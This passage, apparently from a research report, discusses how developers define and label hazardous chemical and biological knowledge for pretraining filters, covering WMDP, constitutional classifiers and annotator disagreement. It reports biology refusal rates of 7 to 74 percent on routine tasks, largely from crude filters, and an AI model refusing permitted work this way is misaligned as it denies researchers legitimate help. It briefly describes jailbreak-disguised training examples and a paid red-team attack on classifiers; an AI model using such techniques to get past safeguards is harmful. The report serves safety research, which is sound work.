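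In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction. In *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) found at least four definitions of that term in federal law. Some depend on the type of weapon and others on whether it could harm a significant number of people, and the offences require different kinds of intent, so the same substance can qualify under one statute but not another. They doubt that drug trafficking fits even the broadest definition, which requires a weapon "designed or intended to cause death", because dealers have good reason to keep their customers alive.

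Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025) points out that the law already allowed governments to respond if anyone used fentanyl as a chemical weapon. An annotator who applied the Convention's test would probably keep a page about treating addiction or policing the drug trade, but one told only that illicit fentanyl is a weapon of mass destruction might remove it.

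### Why names and numbers miss listed chemicals

Export officials also have to check a list of precursors kept by the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which governments coordinate export controls. Costanzi notes that this list names every chemical individually, for practical reasons, while the Schedules also include families of chemicals. Individual names are easier to look up, but they do not cover a closely related chemical that nobody thought to add.

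Even looking up a chemical by name can be difficult. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (2020) summarises an article on the problem. The same chemical can have many synonyms. Chemists also identify substances by registry numbers, but different versions of a chemical, such as one containing an unusual isotope, have different numbers. Where an entry covers a family of chemicals, the list may not name the one being checked. The OPCW's scientific advisers have also warned against relying on registry numbers alone to decide what the Schedules cover.

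Costanzi and collaborators have tried to solve this with software that compares molecular structures. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* describes an early prototype, which contained the individual chemicals and families from eight control lists. American University has since released Chemical Match Finder, a free web application by Costanzi. It converts a chemical's name or other identifier into a molecular structure and checks that structure against the controlled chemicals and families. It can therefore identify a listed chemical under an unfamiliar name, or a chemical that belongs to a listed family but isn't listed individually.

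A blocklist of chemical names would have the same gaps that this software was built to close, and it would also flag much harmless text about plastics and pesticides. Structure matching addresses only the gaps. It can establish that a chemical mentioned on a page is on Schedule 3, which helps a customs officer clearing a shipment, but it would still match both the plant manual and the wartime history.

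### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW set up a working group of 15 experts on AI, which reported in March 2026. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisation struggles with chemical names in its own records. Roughly 90 governments submit declarations, in six languages, and nearly a third of these governments use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten. Translation is especially difficult because a compound's description may vary between languages and naming systems. The group recommended an AI system to extract and search the information, with experts reviewing every record.

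The group also warned that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It wants the OPCW to list signs that someone is misusing AI, such as unusual patterns of queries, anonymised access for sensitive requests, and work with toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". A company might notice the first two while people are using its service, but a pretraining filter runs before the model has any users, so it has no user behaviour to check. The last sign raises the general purpose criterion again, because somebody still has to decide which contexts are legitimate.

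According to the report, the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The working group recommended closer contact with AI developers and scientific publishers, but did not mention filtering the text used to train language models in any of its 16 recommendations. Developers who want a chemical definition for filtering have to adapt one themselves.

### Comparison with biology

Several of these disputes have close parallels in biology, where lists of dangerous organisms also leave gaps and broader definitions also depend on judgement. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* explains that intent is central to both the chemical treaty and its biological counterpart. The argument over vaccine production also has an equivalent in the chemical rules. American advisers wanted officials to check risky biological work whatever its purpose, and the Schedules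 can require a factory to declare a chemical even if it is only making plastic.

Other difficulties are mostly specific to chemicals. Industry makes some potential weapons in enormous quantities, so far more innocent text probably mentions them than mentions a rare pathogen. Police may lawfully use some toxic chemicals on people, and there is no comparable practice with diseases. Because chemicals have synonyms and some list entries cover whole families of them, it is also unusually hard to tell from a page's wording whether it concerns a listed chemical.

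Two chemists should normally agree on whether a compound belongs to a scheduled family, even if nobody has made it, because the answer depends on its structure. Under the American research rules, by contrast, two virologists can disagree about whether an experiment is likely enough to produce a dangerous virus. The chemists may still disagree about whether a page describing the compound belongs in a training corpus.

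## Where the labelled examples come from

Neither the research rules nor the chemical weapons treaty comes with labelled documents, so a developer who adopts one of those definitions still has no seed set. Researchers have published four ways of making one: collecting scientific papers on topics that experts consider hazardous, using language models to generate more documents from those papers, having a model write examples to fit a list of rules, and deriving labels from the internal activity of another model. None of these accounts describes people reading each document and judging how hazardous it was.

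### The experts behind WMDP

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio as their target. It is the set of biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Academics and technical consultants wrote the benchmark's multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of more than $200,000, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark had 4,157 questions in that paper, 1,520 of them on biology. Later work uses a smaller version, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology.

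The experts began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take. In biology, these steps are thinking up an attack, designing, building and testing an agent, and releasing it. They then picked research areas relevant to these steps and wrote questions that an attacker might come across. The biology questions cover six topics: the history of biological weapons and terrorism, dual-use virology, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, the reconstruction of viruses from genetic material, viral vectors (engineered viruses that carry genes into cells), and knowledge that widens access to pathogens.

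Some of these choices are debatable. Li and colleagues included research on viral vectors, which accounts for 345 of the original 1,520 biology questions, because they believed that wide public access to the information was unlikely to be of much value and could do harm. They acknowledge that the research has significant medical benefits. Gene therapies use viral vectors, so a gene therapist might well have drawn the line elsewhere.

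Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science, which a model should keep; expert knowledge close to weapons work; and directly hazardous knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon. They published questions only on the middle level, choosing precursors, neighbours or components of the most hazardous knowledge. A public collection of the most hazardous material would have helped attackers and might have broken American export controls. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as too sensitive to publish. For biology and chemistry, two more experts then checked every question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers advised on the export rules.

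The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. They gave the public and private questions to two models, before and after applying an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge a model has already learned. Each model's score on the private set was close to its score on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones, but weaker evidence that the experts chose the right topics, because the private questions came from the same writing process.

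### What a label in the corpus means

Li and colleagues also released a forget set of 24,453 biology papers and a retain set of 66,360, both from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. According to the appendix, the forget set includes the papers used to generate the benchmark's questions. The retain set is a sample of general biology papers that omits those in the forget set and uses keywords to exclude others on the benchmark's topics.

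The appendix does not mention anyone judging the hazard of individual papers. The expert checks described above applied to the questions. The forget set has about sixteen papers for every biology question in the original benchmark, so it seems unlikely that experts studied each paper closely. O'Brien and colleagues call these papers "expert-curated" and treat their labels as the gold standard, but they note that Li and colleagues did not publish their keywords or say which paper led to which question. "Expert-curated" describes the questions better than the papers. Someone may have checked the papers without the appendix mentioning it, but according to the published description, a paper's label reflects how the team found it.

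A doubtful document, such as the vaccine article, could therefore enter either set without anyone asking whether it would help an attacker. It could enter the forget set if a question-writer took one harmless fact from it, or the retain set, as ordinary biology, if nobody used it and it contained none of the excluded keywords.

For cybersecurity, the team searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for passages containing certain keywords. They then had a language model called Mixtral rate each passage from 0 to 10 according to how much practical detail it gave for carrying out an attack, and kept only passages that scored 9 or more. They instructed Mixtral to treat text that discussed hacking without enough detail to act on as unrelated. This process separated writing about a danger from instructions for causing it, a distinction the biology labels do not make. For chemistry, the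 paper describes no collection of documents, and the team did not try unlearning because they were unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

Two studies suggest that WMDP's labels depend heavily on superficial features. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports that unlearning with a random 5 percent of the forget set worked as well as unlearning with all of it, apparently because a small number of keywords accounted for most of the effect. Unlearning is a different task from training a classifier, but the result implies that thousands of the papers are largely redundant. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a filter built without the WMDP papers. It still distinguished WMDP's questions fairly well from harmless ones in MMLU, a broad benchmark of school, university and professional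 subjects, because the WMDP questions were at expert level. A filter that did well on this test might have learned to recognise difficult science rather than hazardous science. This objection applies less to the two collections of papers, since both consist of research papers.

### Multiplying the corpus with language models

O'Brien and colleagues needed a classifier for web pages, but almost all of WMDP's biology documents are scientific papers. A lecture or news article might present the same knowledge in quite different language. The researchers set some papers aside for validation and testing, which left 15,231 forget papers for training, and used two language models to add variety. The table lists the contents of the resulting seed set.

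| Source of the training documents | Proxy knowledge | Other text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original WMDP documents | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages judged by a language model | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

Of the documents labelled as proxy knowledge, 67.8 percent were rewrites, 22.6 percent came directly from the original corpus, and 9.6 percent were web pages.

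Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each forget paper as an article, a lecture transcript and an exam, and each version kept the paper's label. O'Brien and colleagues do not describe checking whether the rewrites still contained the knowledge that was supposed to make the original a proxy. If a paper was mislabelled, about four documents now had the same wrong label. The proportion of wrong labels stays roughly the same, but the seed set appears to contain far more independent judgements than it does.

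A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had picked out. This was the only step in the biology labelling that compared each document with a written description of the target. The researchers instructed the model to choose the proxy label if a page matched any item on a list, which they withheld from publication. They also told it, "If a text is borderline, assign [1]", where 1 meant proxy knowledge, and to lean the same way for technical text about COVID. Even so, the model gave the proxy label to only about 11 percent of the pages, including those set aside for validation and testing. If the vaccine article had been among these pages and the model had found it borderline, the instruction for borderline texts would have given it the proxy label.

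These judgements also depended on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it performed well on their validation documents, where most of the proxy examples were WMDP papers or rewrites of them. They were therefore fitting the larger model's judgements to labels that reflected how Li and colleagues had collected papers.

To give the classifier more varied examples of text to keep, O'Brien and colleagues added documents from WMDP's cybersecurity forget set, along with texts on subjects such as economics and law. As a result, hacking instructions that Mixtral had rated 9 or 10 for practical detail became examples of acceptable text. This makes sense for a filter that targets only biology, but anyone building a general filter against hazardous knowledge would have to relabel the seed set to reuse it safely.

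### Written rules and synthetic examples

A developer can also write down what counts as harmful and have a model produce examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to screen conversations. Chen and colleagues used the same approach for the pretraining filter discussed earlier. The written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list harmful and harmless categories. In an example about chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry.

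A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, writes questions across all the categories, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model discards any refusals. The developers then translate and paraphrase the examples, and disguise some with known jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Finally, they add ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic obtained from outside contractors rather than from its users' conversations.

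With this method the label comes before the document. The developers know that an answer is harmful because they asked for a harmful one, so nobody has to judge it afterwards. Doubtful cases are harder to produce on request. If a constitution for biology listed vaccine manufacturing as harmless, the model would write plenty of examples like the vaccine article. If the constitution did not mention vaccines, the article's classification would depend on which similar examples the model happened to write. The generating model therefore has a large influence on doubtful cases that the constitution does not cover.

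Sharma and colleagues found that the harmless categories were essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. The method is also easy to revise, because the target can be changed by rewriting the rules and generating new examples. Sharma and colleagues adapted it this way to produce classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. With those classifiers, a model refused more than 95 percent of a held-out set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points.

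These results are impressive for screening conversations, but the method's synthetic examples are questions and answers, while a training corpus contains old textbooks, forum arguments and badly scanned reports. Chen and colleagues suspected this kind of mismatch in their own tests.

### Labels from a model's internal features

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to label individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a document on another subject may contain one relevant sentence. Labelling every token by hand would take far too long. Their models were too small to have dangerous capabilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology.

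They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to become active on a particular kind of text, such as references to drugs. The labelling took several steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 read the descriptions and classified each as medical or non-medical. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical ones.
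3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average.
4. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. In the phrase "insert the catheter", for example, they wanted the label to cover all three words.

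Claude judged descriptions of features without reading the passages, and numerical cut-offs then determined each token's label. Rathi and Radford write that they chose the cut-offs "mostly by inspection". A doubtful token's label can therefore depend on whether the researchers required three standard deviations or four, a choice with no obvious medical meaning.

According to an appendix, the definition of "medical" mostly follows the topics tested in two medical exam benchmarks, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and in the medical parts of MMLU. It includes symptoms, treatments, the drug industry, human physiology and virology. It excludes psychiatry, epidemiology, health policy, pregnancy and childcare. A doctor would find this odd, since psychiatry and obstetrics are ordinary branches of medicine. An article about a drug for postnatal depression fits both the included and the excluded topics, because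 it describes a treatment but concerns psychiatry and childbirth.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the labels are noisy in systematic ways. They also point out that their classifier detects medical knowledge, while their goal is to remove any text that improves medical ability, which is not always the same text.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents, for comparison. In the documents that the resulting classifier called medical, the feature-based method marked only half the tokens as medical. Both results can be reasonable, because a document can be about medicine even if half of its words are not. The choice of what to label (a token, a sentence or a page) therefore affects how much ordinary text gets labelled along with the medical text.

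### When one source supplies the labels and the tests

Suppose the WMDP experts had overlooked a hazardous line of research. Papers on it would not be in the forget set, and some might enter the retain set because no keyword excluded them. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to keep such papers, and a test on other papers from the same two sets would count keeping them as correct. A language model trained on the filtered data would learn the overlooked material, but its WMDP score would not reveal this because the benchmark would have no questions on it.

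The reverse mistake would be just as hard to see. If the experts included a harmless topic, the classifier would remove papers about it, and the model's lower score on those questions would look like improved safety.

Li and colleagues deliberately omitted some areas of dual-use biology that they could not list in public. A classifier may well still catch papers on those areas, since they share vocabulary with the published topics, but no one can check this with the public benchmark.

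The three filtering projects depend on shared sources to different degrees.

| Project | Labels for the classifier | Test of the classifier | Test of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | WMDP documents, rewrites and judged web pages | More documents from the same three sources | WMDP-Bio questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Synthetic examples from written rules | Model-written answers to WMDP and MMLU questions | WMDP and MMLU questions |
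| Rathi and Radford | Features sorted using a definition drawn from medical benchmarks | More tokens labelled in the same way | The same medical benchmarks, other medical text and consumer health questions |

O'Brien and colleagues relied on WMDP the most. They built their blocklist from terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from the 15,231 forget papers. The list caught 98 percent of the proxy documents in a test set derived from WMDP, and they took this as a sign that the filter would remove the vast majority of proxy documents. But the test documents came from the same collection as the terms. Precision was 58 percent on that test set and fell to 44 percent when they added the judged web pages.

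O'Brien and colleagues also used the forget set to attack the finished models. They used it as the biology text for adversarial fine-tuning, and they put abstracts from it in prompts to test whether the models could use the information. They stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio. Their results are strong evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning the kind of biology in WMDP, and that the missing knowledge is hard to add later. However, none of these tests can show whether WMDP covers the right biology.

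Chen and colleagues' training labels were more separate from the WMDP benchmark because they came from written rules. But they made their harmful test documents by having a model answer WMDP questions, and also used WMDP questions to test the finished models. Despite this overlap, their two-classifier filter failed to lower WMDP scores. Tests with such overlap can still show that a filter has failed, but they are weaker evidence that a filter works.

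In Rathi and Radford's study, the overlap extends to the text used to measure the main result. They estimate that filtering set back their largest model's learning of medicine as much as training it with about 7,000 times less computation would have. They measured this by how well the model predicted medical papers, from which they had removed unrelated tokens using the feature-based method. The labelling method therefore helped determine both what was filtered from training and what text was used in the test. The consumer health questions are a more independent check, because they are things people commonly search for and played no part in the definition. The filtered models also did much worse on those questions, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.

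### The case for a shared target

The best argument for using WMDP for everything is that it makes results comparable. If every team chose its own definition of hazardous knowledge, nobody could tell whether one method worked better than another or just had an easier target. O'Brien and colleagues could compare filtering with safeguards applied after training only because both aimed at the same knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives another reason for choosing WMDP. Some rival benchmarks require extra training on their own documents before the experiment starts, which can damage a model's general abilities and confuse the results. Li and colleagues also had a practical motive, because earlier tests of hazardous capabilities were mostly private and outside researchers could not use them to develop safeguards.

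This defence seems right for comparing methods, and researchers still follow the practice. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses WMDP's documents as the forget set and its questions as the test. But even comparisons suffer when researchers tune their methods to a fixed test. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, argues that it is easy to design methods that do well on the fixed questions without working more generally. It adds that most papers cite their scores uncritically, although Li and colleagues had warned that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety".

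Developers who use a shared benchmark can still add a separate test. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their early classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten harmful questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours, nobody found one that drew out answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The attackers did get some harmful information, and this version refused far too many harmless requests, but the attackers did not derive their methods from the constitution. Pretraining filters have no close equivalent yet. Biosecurity experts who had never seen the seed set could label a random sample of the corpus, which would be slow and expensive but would test the definition as well as the classifier.

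### Audits of the WMDP questions

O'Brien and colleagues checked the quality of WMDP-Bio and found it easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. Three language models that were shown the answer choices without the questions scored between 50 and 55 percent, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, almost a third. A model can evidently do well on much of the benchmark by spotting which answer sounds right.

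They removed those 405 questions to make a harder set of 868. For another version, they dropped 197 questions that make sense only alongside their answer choices, and scored models on the probability they assigned to each answer without seeing the others. Li and colleagues had noted that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model might recall an answer without understanding it.

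The shortcuts inflate the scores but do not account for the effect of filtering. On all 1,273 questions, accuracy fell from 52.8 percent for the unfiltered model to 39.9 percent for the model trained with the strongest filter. On the harder set, it fell from 43.2 to 34.7 percent. In both cases, the filtered model lost a little under half of its margin over guessing. These checks covered the questions, but O'Brien and colleagues report no similar audit of the 24,453 papers used to train their classifier.

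## When experts and annotators disagree

A developer can check a set of labels by having a second person label the same documents without seeing the first person's answers. Where the two disagree, the developer has to pick one label or drop the document, and the sensible choice depends on why they disagreed.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when an annotator skims a page or answers a slightly different question from the one in the instructions. Some comes from missing context, because the annotator does not know the science, has not read the full definition or cannot tell who the text is for. The rest is real disagreement about how dangerous a document must be to justify removing it. Two biologists may understand a document equally well, agree on what a reader could do with it, and still disagree about whether to remove it. Better annotation reduces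 the first two kinds of disagreement but does not resolve the third.

*Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) gives examples of disagreement that can be fixed. An expert and several language models classified laboratory tests by format, such as cell-based or organism-based. The expert at first relied heavily on the wording of the titles, and often changed answers after seeing the models' evidence. In one case the expert had missed that the official definition counts single-celled organisms as organisms. *ReviewScore* (2025), a study in which people assessed peer reviews of machine-learning papers, traced most disagreement to annotators working outside their own field. More care would probably not have resolved the disagreement on the H5N1 board, whose members split 12 to 6 over the same manuscript.

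Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a similar division for safety labels in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, but their middle category is ambiguity in the written policy. They point out that this ambiguity overlaps with differences in values, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between two views of what the rule should be. One example is "substantially" in the hypothetical definition of text that would "substantially help" someone produce a biological weapon. With a more exact word, annotators would agree more often, but only because the developer had decided for them which text counts.

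### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when most documents are harmless. Two people who called everything harmless without reading it would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

Chance here means the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned as many "hazardous" labels as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

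In this invented example, two reviewers read 1,000 documents.

| | B: hazardous | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: hazardous | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A: harmless | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 documents, so P_o is 0.96. Each calls 4 percent hazardous, so P_e is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or 0.9232. Kappa is therefore 0.0368 ÷ 0.0768, or about 0.48, which is "moderate" on the scale given in *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026). But of the 60 documents that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 20.

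The gap can be wider in practice. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a literature review, had two people screen 51 records for relevance. They agreed on 36, or 71 percent, but kappa was only 0.11. Both wanted to keep only three of the 18 records that at least one wanted to keep.

Like precision and F1, kappa depends on the mix of documents. If the hypothetical reviewers had both called 480 documents hazardous and 480 harmless, and disagreed on the other 40 as before, raw agreement would still be 96 percent but kappa would be 0.92. A kappa measured on a seed set with many hazardous examples therefore poorly predicts how well the same people would agree on the corpus.

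### What a split means for a corpus

The developer could remove whatever either reviewer flags, trust one reviewer, or remove only what both flag. The last column gives each share as a number of documents in a corpus of 400 million.

| Rule | Removed from 1,000 | Share | Removed from 400 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Either reviewer flags it | 60 | 6% | 24 million |
| One chosen reviewer flags it | 40 | 4% | 16 million |
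| Both reviewers flag it | 20 | 2% | 8 million |

The reviewers agree 96 percent of the time, but the strictest and most lenient rules still differ by 16 million documents. Under the middle rule, switching from one reviewer to the other replaces half of the removed documents without changing the total.

This arithmetic only works if the 1,000 documents are a random sample of the corpus, and a real seed set is not. Developers collect hazardous examples for it because a classifier needs many of them to learn from. About 34 percent of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' seed set had the proxy label, and a blocklist had already selected its web pages. Applying that share to 400 million documents would mean removing 136 million. Disagreement is probably also more common in a seed set than in a random sample, because documents close to the subject of weapons are harder to judge than recipes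 or football reports. A random sample would avoid both problems, but if only 0.2 percent of the corpus were hazardous, a sample of 1,000 documents would include about two hazardous ones.

### Turning several labels into one

Majority vote gives every annotator equal weight and takes the most common answer. Using it to find the true label assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for estimating how reliable each annotator is. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, the Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each answer for each true label. The model also assumes that once the true label is known, one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. The method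 typically starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

Suppose the Dawid–Skene model estimates that a biologist flags 90 percent of hazardous documents and 2 percent of harmless ones, while two other annotators each flag 60 percent of hazardous documents and 30 percent of harmless ones. Only the biologist flags a certain page, so a majority vote calls it harmless. Under the model, the biologist's flag is 45 times as likely for a hazardous page as for a harmless one, and each of the other annotators' decisions not to flag it is 0.57 times as likely. The model multiplies these ratios, which makes the three answers together about 14.7 times as likely for a hazardous page. The page therefore has a 79 percent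 chance of being hazardous if a fifth of the seed set is hazardous, but only a 13 percent chance if one document in a hundred is.

*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes Dawid–Skene as a weighted voting rule. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compared it with majority vote on synthetic data. When a few experts worked among many careless workers, Dawid–Skene identified the experts, while majority vote did badly. When there were two types of item and some workers were expert in only one, Dawid–Skene gave those workers too much weight on the other type and mislabelled it. The same could happen with a seed set that mixes virology and chemistry, if a good virologist's labels get too much weight on nerve agents.

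The independence assumption is also doubtful for specialists who trained on the same textbooks, because the model would count a shared mistake as several separate confirmations. A more basic problem is that the model cannot represent two defensible answers. If a third of the annotators consistently used a lower threshold for hazard than the rest, the model would probably estimate that they flag too many harmless documents and give their flags less weight, whether they were careless or more cautious on principle.

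### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers think combining labels throws away useful information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), called it a myth that each item has one correct label. Disagreement can show that a text is vague or that the categories overlap, and they warned that more detailed guidelines may suppress it without improving the labels. Barbara Plank (2022) prefers the term "human label variation" and argues that researchers should publish each annotator's labels and account for the variation when training and testing models. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues' jury learning (2022) trains a model to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, and the system returns that jury's predicted verdict.

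For a training-data filter, the developer might choose a jury of virologists, public health officials and biosecurity specialists and set the proportion of each. The developer would at least have to state whose judgement counts, whereas under a majority vote that depends on which annotators happened to be hired.

One objection is that the filter must still keep or remove each document, so someone eventually has to reduce the variation to a single decision. Another is that part of the variation is plain error. Whether a laboratory procedure works is a matter of fact, and a wrong answer doesn't need to be represented as a perspective. Even *DICES Dataset* (2023), which collected more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations to study disagreement, says that better ways are still needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. Qualified raters are also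 scarce. Part of DICES has 123 raters for each conversation, and few developers could find that many people able to judge a virology protocol.

Giving weight to minority views can also make a filter remove more. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that the system treats anything a group considers harmful as harmful. In the invented example, that resembles removing whatever either reviewer flags, which would remove 24 million documents instead of 8 million. A minority who thought that the filter removed too much would gain nothing. Given these objections, variation in the labels cannot replace a decision about where to draw the line, but the objections are not a reason to discard individual labels, which cost almost nothing to store once annotators have produced them.

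### How far experts differ on dual-use research

The most relevant measurements come from *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025). The study asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers assessed each project, using questions adapted from the US government's guide to dual-use research.

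For two projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied at least as much as the students' did. The experts also estimated how much current synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern. They had the official definition in front of them, but their answers ranged from 3 to 100 percent.

The reviewers then decided which of eight precautions to recommend, such as more training, tighter security or stopping the project. Two randomly chosen experts agreed on about 60 percent of these decisions. Experts recommended an average of 2.43 precautions per project, and if they had picked that many at random, they would have agreed about 58 percent of the time. This comparison is rough, because some precautions were much more popular than others, but it suggests that experts agreed little more often than they would have by chance.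 They agreed most often, 81 percent of the time, on whether to modify or stop a project, largely because few wanted to do either.

Eight experts answered questions about a project that used insects to carry protective viruses to crops, and two of them would have stopped it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts would stop the project, a random committee of five would include none of those experts about 24 percent of the time. Two institutions could therefore follow the same rules and reach different decisions because of who was on their committees.

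Greene and colleagues chose projects that had raised concern but were not obviously dangerous, so their results probably apply more to the borderline documents in a seed set than to the clear ones. Their reviewers also worked alone and could not question the scientists. The researchers expect real committees to vary less, but the study's conditions were closer to annotation than to committee work.

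Some of this disagreement looks fixable. Students rated a project to make the psychedelic psilocybin much riskier than experts did (3.5 against 1.8 out of 5), possibly because the two groups differed on whether illegal drugs count as a dual-use issue. A sentence in the instructions could settle that. Longer questionnaires may not help much, since the students' average ratings barely changed after they worked through the government's questions. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* adds that reviews that rely on scientists to report their own work can fail because few scientists are aware of how others might misuse it.

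People may also disagree about documents because they disagree about the threat. Crystal Boddie and colleagues surveyed 59 experts and found that their opinions on the risk of bioweapons were quite diverse, according to Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat*.

### Labels for biology text and questions

Annotators can agree very closely when their task is narrow. In *BioDisclose* (2026), two people graded 250 language-model responses on a four-level scale of how much restricted biomedical detail each response disclosed, and reached a kappa of 0.93. They looked for critical details specific to each scenario, so they did not have to decide what was dangerous from a general definition. The sample also covered all four levels, so it presumably included many clear cases.

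Two newer tests of when models refuse biology questions do not report how often experts agreed about hazard. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 prompts in three risk sets. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. This should produce cleaner labels, but the final set doesn't show how many prompts the reviewers argued over, changed or rejected. The paper does report that three grading models reached consensus on about 96 percent of answers, but those models judged whether an answer contained what the user had asked for, which is an easier question than whether a prompt is hazardous.

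Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, write that a biosecurity refusal test has "no single correct answer", because how much risk is acceptable depends on values as well as facts. Across 16 combinations of models and agent software, refusal rates for routine tasks adapted from published research ranged from 7 to 74 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that developers have no consensus on how much research value to give up for safety. But most refusals came from automatic filters that seemed to react to words such as "pathogen", so some of the range reflects crude filtering rather than developers' considered positions.

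The study closest to labelling a corpus used models instead of people. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b score the titles and abstracts of 1,000 biology preprints against 17 dual-use criteria. Each model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works with more than two raters and with graded scores. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

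GPT-4.1's alphas ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. In the paper's figures for individual criteria, GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on seven of the 17 and gpt-oss-120b on five, but the paper gives totals of eight and ten. Both models were fairly consistent about whether an abstract involved a worrying pathogen (0.78 and 0.84) but inconsistent about whether it revealed synthesis routes (0.33 and 0.31). The second question matters more to a filter, but judging how much a passage reveals takes interpretation, while an organism's name is easy to spot.

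Experts can disagree about biology papers even when hazard is not the issue. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts answered set questions about 24 papers on microbes and cancer, and their agreement on the multiple-choice questions, measured by alpha, was 0.34. According to the paper, one different answer changes alpha a lot when there are only three raters per question. In *Steps toward developing an algorithm to facilitate recognition of translational science*, reviewers decided whether publications counted as translational science, a rather abstract category. For laboratory studies, their median kappa was −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Neither study measured agreement about hazardous chemistry.

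### General safety labels

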